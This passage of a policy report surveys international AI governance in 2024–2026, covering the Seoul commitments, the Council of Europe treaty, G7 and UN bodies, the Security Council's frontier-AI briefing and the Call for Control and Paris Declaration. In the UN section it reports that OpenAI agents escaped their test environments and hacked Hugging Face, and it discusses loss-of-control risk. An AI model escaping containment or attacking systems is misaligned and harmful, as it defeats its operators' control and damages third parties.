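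A low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promises, because the 65 criteria require more than the Seoul text does and the team graded documents rather than conduct. The missing pause levels matter more than the total scores, since the companies promised to stop when risk becomes intolerable. The 20 signatories produced only twelve frameworks, which also suggests that several companies missed the simplest commitment, to publish one.

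*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring conduct, though it covered an earlier set of American pledges from 2023. It scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%. A low score there may partly reflect secrecy, because a company that guards its weights well has reason not to explain how.

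Complaints under the Seoul commitments are hard to settle because the text names no body to decide whether a company has kept them. In August 2025, for example, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing safety test details at the same time. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

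The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only agreement here drafted as binding law. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Israel. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and the first signatories signed it in Vilnius on 5 September.

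Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) covers activities throughout the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, regardless of the system's size or capability. The treaty therefore covers a specialised fraud-scoring tool used by welfare agencies, even though the tool falls outside the EU's definition of systemic risk.

If a welfare agency in a country bound by the Convention wants to use that tool, Article 16 requires the country to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks. These must reflect the context of use and how severe and likely the harm is, continue through the system's life, and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, the agency would consult the people whose rights are at stake, and test the tool before first use and again after any significant change. A claimant whose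 benefits stopped would be entitled to enough information to contest the decision, and to a way to complain to a competent authority. The country must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it decides whether to impose one.

The treaty would perhaps change little in countries that already have strong laws. It repeatedly requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms that existing legislation, administrative measures or even non-binding guidance may be enough. The report also says the treaty is not intended to create new human rights. Its main effect would be to make states apply their existing human rights commitments to AI and account to one another for doing so.

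The Council of Europe's AI treaty applies in full to private companies acting for the state, such as one running a welfare system under contract. For other private companies, such as a bank using an AI tool to screen its customers, each country must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Norway has chosen direct application and Ukraine other measures, according to the Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU will rely on its AI Act. Under either option, countries have a binding duty to address private-sector risk, but they can meet it with voluntary measures.

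The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this difference to the treaty's negotiation within a human rights organisation, whose treaties bind governments. The objection is still serious for systemic risk, because private companies build nearly all the leading models. But a stricter clause might have kept out some of the states where those companies are based. The drafters expected countries that chose the looser option to tighten their approach over time.

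A country need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's own democratic institutions. The treaty covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when people use them for civilian purposes. It does not cover national defence at all. The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, shows how much the national security exception could exclude. The explanatory report lists retirement as a stage in a system's life, so withdrawing a model could count as an activity under the treaty, but a government acting on security grounds could claim the exception.

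The treaty also excludes research and development on AI systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An accident while training a frontier model might therefore fall outside the treaty until the model escaped or harmed someone. States would still have to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about risks found in research.

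Of the slower risks, the treaty best covers harm to public debate. Article 5 requires measures to protect people's fair access to debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Jobs appear only in the preamble, where states encourage one another to consider effects on employment, and the explanatory report acknowledges that the treaty does not expressly regulate economic and market matters. A country could therefore comply fully even if all its hospitals came to depend on one foreign supplier.

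Each country that joins the treaty must give one or more independent bodies the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance at home. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, oversees compliance internationally. Each country reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help to settle disputes amicably. It has no inspectors and cannot impose fines, and the treaty gives no court a role in disputes between states. A country can leave the treaty with a little over three months' notice.

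The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. Three months must then pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch record listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Even if the other four ratifications had come the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

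Britain, the United States, Norway, Israel and several others signed the treaty on the first day but had not ratified it more than two years later. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). China and India took no part in the negotiations. They could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only by invitation with the consent of every existing party.

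### Paris, New Delhi and Evian

The summits broadened their focus while the treaty was awaiting ratification. Bletchley was an "AI Safety Summit", but the "AI Action Summit" that France hosted in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, also covered investment, jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. In the resulting statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, called on countries to make the technology accessible, open and trustworthy, to avoid concentrated markets and to steer its effects on work. This statement came much closer than Bletchley's to addressing the gradual risks of job loss and concentrated power.

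The United States and Britain, two of the countries most involved in frontier AI, declined to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government thought the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. No country was required to report on what it did afterwards.

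The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 shifted the focus further towards adopting AI. Its declaration concentrated on access to computing power and data, skills, and the use of AI for economic growth and social good, with safe and trusted AI as one theme among several. More than 80 countries endorsed it, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. Its measures are voluntary, which probably helped it gain that support. A group of companies also promised to test models in more languages and to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs, though the companies would choose what data to release.

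Access had become urgent by the time the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the American order against Anthropic's two models. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that, for the first time, the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined a working session with the leaders. Companies from every G7 country attended, along with one from India. The organisers called the lunch session "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption", according to the Policy Center for the New South.

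Von der Leyen, who in 2023 had asked for tests, incident reports and alerts, also attended. She now argued that Europe and the United States would both gain if Europeans could "safely use the best AI models", as quoted in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Safety was also discussed. President Emmanuel Macron urged the rich democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum to draw up guardrails, Newsday (2026) reported.

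The G7 leaders' written requests were modest. In *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, especially in finance, while considering productivity and labour markets. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more. These instructions are useful, but they are addressed to officials who already meet, set no deadline and place no duty on any company.

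The same statement includes a general aim of reducing "excessive dependencies" in critical technologies, but no promise of access to frontier models and no notice period before a government withdraws one. It does call on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, in a passage mainly about energy and trade. The United States could sign that without giving anything up, since it had justified its order on national security grounds.

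Bitter also reports that the leaders unanimously agreed to share data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. If they do, it would be the closest any of these meetings has come to von der Leyen's pillar on testing. Bitter sees the other members seeking both cooperation with the United States and independence from it, and points out that the arrangement leaves out China. The Bletchley summit included China but required very little of its participants. A trusted-partner scheme could require more because members would get something valuable in return, but it would not protect a hospital in a non-member country from a sudden withdrawal.

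| Agreement | Legal force | Risks covered | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Voluntary, for developers | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying models, bias, disinformation, chain reactions | Companies' own reports, published by the OECD |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Non-binding | Severe harm from frontier AI | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary, for companies | Severe risks from frontier models | Published frameworks; outside researchers grade them |
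| Council of Europe Convention (2024) | Binding once in force; one ratification of the five needed | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | National oversight bodies; reports to a Conference of the Parties |
| Paris statement (2025) | Non-binding; US and Britain declined | Unequal access, market concentration, work, energy use | None |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Non-binding | Mainly unequal access and skills; some safety | None |
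| Evian growth statement (2026) | Non-binding | Finance, cybersecurity, labour markets | None; work passes to existing G7 groups |

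## What can the United Nations do while the United States and China disagree?

Most governments had no seat at Evian, and many belong to none of the smaller groups that write rules for AI. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* quotes a World Economic Forum figure that 118 countries are party to no significant international AI initiative. The United Nations includes all of them. In its General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, other countries can outvote the United States and China, but resolutions on subjects like AI are not binding. The Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto such a decision.

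### From two resolutions to two bodies

The United States and China agreed on two AI resolutions at the UN in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Neither went to a vote. Both left out military uses and created no obligations, so their supporters gave up very little.

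Secretary-General António Guterres had by then asked a group of experts, the UN AI Advisory Body, what institutions the UN should have. Their *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* warned that the benefits of AI might reach only "a club of the rich". In September 2024, their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN's secretariat. The experts also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend creating one yet.

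*The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024) responded to a leaked draft, arguing that networks of governments and experts were already producing unprecedented cooperation on AI. Kerry wrote that the UN should help countries gain access and skills, not build an overarching structure on top of others' work. Governments acted first on the panel and the dialogue, neither of which has power over anyone, so the result is closer to Kerry's advice than he had feared from the draft.

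United Nations member states agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Consensus here means that no state insisted on a vote, and a government can let a text pass without much liking it. The Dialogue formally launched on 25 September, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*.

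The table sets the two new bodies beside the Security Council, which took up frontier AI a year later.

| Body | Task | Members | Output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Assess evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | 40 experts | Annual reports and shorter briefs | Makes no policy recommendations |
| Global Dialogue | Bring governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss AI governance | Open to all 193 member states | A summary by its two chairs; in 2027, agreed "common understandings" | Cannot set binding rules |
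| Security Council | Maintain international peace and security | 15 states, five of them permanent | Briefings, statements and resolutions, some of them binding | Any permanent member can veto a resolution |

### A panel that does not give advice

The Panel's experts serve for three years in a personal capacity and hold exchanges with the General Assembly twice a year, according to Global Radar's *New places for AI Governance at the UN* (2025). The Panel is modelled on the climate panel, which von der Leyen had also wanted to copy. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The consensus of August 2025 had ended by February 2026, when the General Assembly voted on the members' appointment, with 117 states in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against.

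The Panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's seven subject areas, which run from the science of AI through the economy and security to human rights and child safety. These cover a broader range than the frontier risks in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also leads. One finding is that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A rule on training frontier models would therefore reach only about a tenth of that capacity if both countries stayed outside it.

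Bengio and Ressa left out policy recommendations because they thought advice would politicise the evidence. This is a sensible choice for a body that needs the trust of governments that disagree. A finding that AI agents can escape from test environments is harder to dismiss when it doesn't come with a demand for inspections. But a government can also welcome the report and change nothing. It is also difficult for individuals to keep evidence separate from advice, since Bengio himself later proposed specific policies at the Security Council in September.

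An annual report is slow for a technology that changes this quickly, so the Panel also publishes briefs on single topics. One brief, published by the opening of the General Assembly in September, explained how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Two months is fast for an international assessment but would be far too slow for a warning, so a separate system would have to provide warnings.

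### What governments agreed in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations also took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the meeting. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

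Six months of consultations had already shown a division that has little to do with the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues report that, among the groups that sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, only governments ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. According to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights and technology, more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. A ministry without enough computers or engineers can reasonably worry more about having too little AI than too much.

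López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
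- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place for every country to meet.

Delegations seem unlikely to oppose most of this. The distinction between capacity and access is the most useful part, because the two protect a country against different things. A country can lose access to a foreign model in an evening, as Anthropic's customers found in June, but it would still have any engineers who can test a model, run an open one and keep a hospital's booking system working.

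Governments still disagree on much more than they agree on. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the chairs as writing that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Governments have not agreed on what to govern, what to deal with first or who should do it, and a framework would need to answer all three questions. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in which some participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see where it would lead.

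The next session will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, chaired by Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea. They have to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. This is harder than producing a summary, because two ambassadors can describe a disagreement in a summary without resolving it, but an agreed text needs the consent of the governments that disagree. The review also matters for the Dialogue's future, since its present mandate covers only the New York session, while the Panel has three years.

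One way to make that text useful is to pick a subject on which governments can be specific. Child protection is the most likely choice, because it came up repeatedly in Geneva and no country loses a strategic advantage by protecting children from chatbots. Guterres has already proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, and at Evian the G7 leaders adopted their own call for a safer digital space for minors.

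The United Nations could also let each government choose which parts of an agreement to accept. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a single roadmap with annexes that governments would negotiate and carry out. It would include a common framework for evaluating frontier models, fairer access to the technology and more compatible national rules. If states could adopt the annexes separately, a government that rejected shared evaluations might still accept the annex on access. This would keep more countries involved, but the countries that develop frontier models could easily be the ones that reject the evaluation annex.

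### Human rights and the case for a universal forum

*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares governments' statements at the Geneva meeting and criticizes what some left out. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The post concludes that a human rights approach divides countries, which is hard to reconcile with the chairs' view that governments were converging on rights.

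However, a missing phrase is weak evidence of what a government thinks. Japan has signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, so it evidently doesn't object to linking the two. A joint statement by more than a hundred countries is also likely to leave out anything that any of them dislikes. The comparison shows that human rights are not yet a shared starting point at the UN, but not how many governments would vote against them.

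Civil society groups, by contrast, complained about procedure. At an event in Geneva, participants agreed that international AI forums have created places to talk but do not show how outside contributions affect the results, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI MAP AI Geneva Event Report*. A group that sends in one of 1,500 submissions cannot easily find out whether anybody used it.

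Defenders of the Dialogue answer that a universal forum has a legitimacy that the G7 cannot have. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, this is the main reason many of the countries that pushed for the Dialogue want to work through the UN, the only platform on which every country can help shape the rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) makes a similar case but acknowledges that including everyone makes it difficult to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

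A compromise text is more useful on some subjects than on others. A common definition of an AI incident becomes more useful with every country that adopts it, even if the wording is a compromise. A compromise on rights can do damage, because a government that uses AI to watch its critics could cite a weak UN text as proof that it meets the international standard. According to a post on EJIL: Talk!, access to AI and the ability to set conditions on that access are a more workable theme than rights or basic governance principles, which don't give governments a common starting point. The post argues that access fits the UN's work on development and could produce real commitments. Countries that want stronger protection for rights would still have the Council of Europe's treaty, if it enters into force.

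### Frontier AI at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 France, as president of the Security Council that month, held a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI before, including in a September 2025 debate chaired by South Korea's president (CADE, *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*). But this was its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

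The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why a commercial technology belonged there. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, is a good precedent for this reasoning because it required every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A model that helped such a group make a pathogen would raise much the same concern.

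The argument covers deliberate misuse well, and it could extend to an AI system that escaped its operators and attacked computers abroad. It would be a stretch to apply it to job losses in Manila or to hospitals that rely on one supplier. A framework that ran through the Security Council would therefore focus narrowly on frontier models, as most other recent texts do.

Bengio, one of four people from outside government who briefed the meeting, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also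 called for the licensing of frontier AI. Licensing would be the strictest of these measures because a developer would need permission before acting, while reporting begins only after something has gone wrong.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are, and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure to share newly found weaknesses.

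Dario Amodei of Anthropic arranged his proposals roughly by difficulty. Countries could start with narrow agreements that all can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. They would also need ways to assess frontier models and verify each other's promises. Finally, he proposed global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security.

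The history of biological weapons suggests that his order is about right. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from developing such weapons, with or without AI, but its members have never agreed on a system of inspections. A new ban aimed at AI could still help by requiring governments to make companies put safeguards in their models, but without verification it would have the same weakness as the convention.

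All three men wanted incident reporting, and both chief executives wanted common standards. Their agreement is encouraging, but Altman and Amodei also have commercial reasons for it. A global standard would bind their competitors too, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more worried about only a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, and he warned against making decisions out of fear. His company depends on open models, so he had a commercial interest as well.

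### Why the United States says no

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said that concerns about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He instead offered allies and partners a share in the benefits. He had already said at the New Delhi summit in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, because bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back adoption (AFP, 2026, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*).

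There are serious arguments against international oversight of AI. International rules are slow to negotiate and correct, and a rule written for the models of 2026 could be obsolete before most countries had ratified it. American law already applies to the companies that run most of the world's largest AI computers, so the United States can act on a danger without waiting for other countries. An international inspectorate would also bring foreign officials close to trade secrets and to information that could help an attacker. American officials could easily see a UN body as a way for rival countries to slow American companies while those countries' own developers carried on.

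The United States accepts some controls on AI. On 29 September, six days after the Council meeting, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

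Safety teams, audits and minimum standards are close to what Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for. The main difference is who decides. Six American companies made these commitments to their own government. A health ministry in Kenya that relies on one of their models would benefit if the audits made the models safer, but it would have no say over what the auditors looked for and would probably learn what they found only if the company or the White House chose to tell it.

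The June order against Anthropic is the best argument against the American position that AI should stay free of global control. That position is difficult to defend to other countries when one government has already exercised such control.

### What China offers instead

China presents itself as the more cooperative power. It does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Xi Jinping's position with that of President Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

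China's reasons are also understandable. It has far less computing power than the United States, and American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. At the UN it can work with a large group of developing countries that share its interest in wider access. Chinese officials say they want to help those countries build their own capacity and narrow an "intelligence gap", and they contrast this with an exclusive club. Chinese companies have partly supported this claim by releasing open models that anyone can download. Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought these models had helped other countries more than Chinese diplomacy had.

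China gives up little by supporting UN oversight as long as the UN has no inspectors. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) observes that neither country shows much interest in opening its laboratories to an international presence. The two governments publicly disagree about whether the UN should govern AI, but they may be closer to agreement on who may enter a frontier laboratory.

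China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's summit of Asian and Pacific economies. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. This description does not suggest a regulator with powers to test models or punish violations.

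In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, speakers said the organisation's members are mostly large emerging economies, with no Western countries and few African ones. Some thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They were speaking at a forum run by Western think tanks only days after the signing, which is perhaps too soon to judge a new institution. But the shortage of African members is awkward for a project meant to help countries that AI has left behind. The organisation also has only 29 signatories, whereas 163 delegations had gone to Geneva less than two weeks earlier.

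The organisation could complement the UN by paying for training and computing power that the UN cannot afford. It could also give China a friendlier place to settle questions that it would otherwise have to argue about at the UN. The United States leads a rival group on chips and supply chains, Pax Silica, and some participants in the same discussion feared that the two groups together would push countries to choose sides.

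### Which jobs suit a consensus body

Of a framework's five jobs, assessing evidence suits the UN best. The Panel doesn't need American or Chinese permission to publish, and it has kept working despite the American vote against its members. In the thirty-country case, it could collect and combine what governments know about their suppliers.

Sharing benefits is also possible, because it requires willing donors rather than unanimous consent, but the difficulty is money. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) lists lack of funding as the new bodies' first problem, before the rivalry between the United States and China and the absence of enforcement. Teaching officials to test a model is fairly cheap, but the UN cannot afford to buy them a data centre.

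When setting standards, a body that works by consensus can agree on definitions, reporting forms and protections that no major power objects to. It could recommend a notice period for withdrawing models but could not enforce one. It would almost certainly not agree on a threshold at which training had to stop.

The United Nations is the wrong body to be in charge in an emergency because it has to consult 193 governments. It could keep a list of contacts and pass warnings to countries that would not otherwise receive them. The most sensitive exchanges are already happening elsewhere, since the United States and China have made their own narrow deal on AI incidents.

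The UN cannot check compliance for now, because neither government wants to give the necessary access to its laboratories. PassBlue cites the history of nuclear energy as a reason for some hope. In 1953 an agreement between Washington and Moscow looked impossible, yet the International Atomic Energy Agency was at work four years later, after both sides decided that seeing was better than guessing. This suggests that an AI agency could be set up quickly, but the precedent is less encouraging about what it could inspect. The nuclear agency's inspectors have mostly checked countries without nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers never opened their weapons programmes to it in the same way. A similar AI agency might inspect a data centre in Brazil but not the leading American and Chinese developers.

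If Washington and Beijing ever agreed that a particular danger was serious enough, and no other permanent member objected, the Security Council could impose a duty on every country within days, without waiting for ratifications. There is a precedent in Resolution 1540, which passed unanimously and requires all countries to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors. Until the two governments agree, a government that wants inspections or firm limits on AI will have to arrange them with countries that already share its view.

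## What can like-minded countries do on their own?

Governments that want more than the UN can agree on have practical reasons to work in smaller groups. They can reach agreement faster because fewer ministries have to approve each sentence. Norway and Finland launched the first large declaration of autumn 2026, and France hosted the second seven weeks later. Countries can also share technical work, such as testing models, that few of them could pay for alone. Together they also make up a market that an AI company would not want to lose.

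Small groups of like-minded countries agree quickly partly because the countries most likely to object have stayed out. For AI, these include the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. The main objection to such groups is that they can regulate most developers but not the most important ones.

### Who counts as like-minded

Like-minded countries are states that cooperate because they share a concern or aim about AI, even if their political systems differ greatly. For example, Germany, Norway and Canada signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026 alongside Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments face far fewer domestic checks on their power. The leaders wrote that AI must stay under "human direction, oversight and control" and within international law, but they did not mention democracy or human rights.

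Leaving those words out probably helped, since a human rights approach had divided governments in Geneva two months earlier. But the omission also limits what the group can do later. A government that uses AI to watch its critics could claim to honour the Call because the AI remains under human control, unless someone held that government to the human rights treaties that form part of international law.

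Other groups of countries have different values or interests in common. In November, British and Norwegian ministers based a bilateral agreement on "shared democratic values". *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States and eight partners agreed the same month to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. The United States therefore also has like-minded partners, but on security and supply rather than on oversight of developers.

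### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September, two days before the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI. The original text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatories, two of them Finnish. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, for which Ursula von der Leyen signed.

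Reports differ on how many countries initially backed the Call. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day later, lists 21 countries and the Commission. The Call stayed open for endorsement, and about 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

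France, Britain, Japan, India and South Korea, as well as the United States and China, were missing from the list of signatories at launch. Elgodjam (2026), in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, warned against treating a missing signature as opposition. This was sensible, because France, Britain and Japan all signed a similar text in November.

In the first of three requests, the leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. Asking companies for this is odd, since only governments can make testing mandatory. The twenty governments did not promise to pass such a law at home, though they could have.

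The second request was for governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa were among the signatories. Access to evaluation is very useful to a government that buys models but has nobody to test them.

The leaders' most ambitious request was for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can shut down a power grid without human help. The institution would already have set the standard for measuring that ability. It would help other states confirm the result and then call governments to a meeting, but nothing in the Call would let it stop the developer.

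The wording also allows much weaker measures. An institution could "enable" verification by approving test methods without sending inspectors, and a government could "explore" the idea by joining a working group. Because the request is addressed to UN members, the coalition would still need the cooperation of governments that have so far refused it. The Call is better understood as an attempt to build support for a wider institution than as a plan to do without one.

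### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, some of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, also known as the Paris Call.

The fuller official list of signatories, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Reports from the day before gave six countries and ten companies (Stanciuc, 2026; *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*; Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Sakana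 AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The Canadian government said that the declaration remained open, so more may have signed since.

The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The Dutch list also does not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted commitments that the US government had not, which shows that a coalition can bring in some American companies without their government.

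The coalition's membership keeps changing. Only five of the 20 countries on the Call's launch list are also on the Dutch list for Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the European Commission are missing from the Dutch list. A company would therefore have trouble finding out which governments it was dealing with.

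The signatories made three main commitments:

- They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
- They accept that everyone who develops or deploys AI is responsible according to their role, and promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.
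- They will share information, report incidents and build early warning systems.

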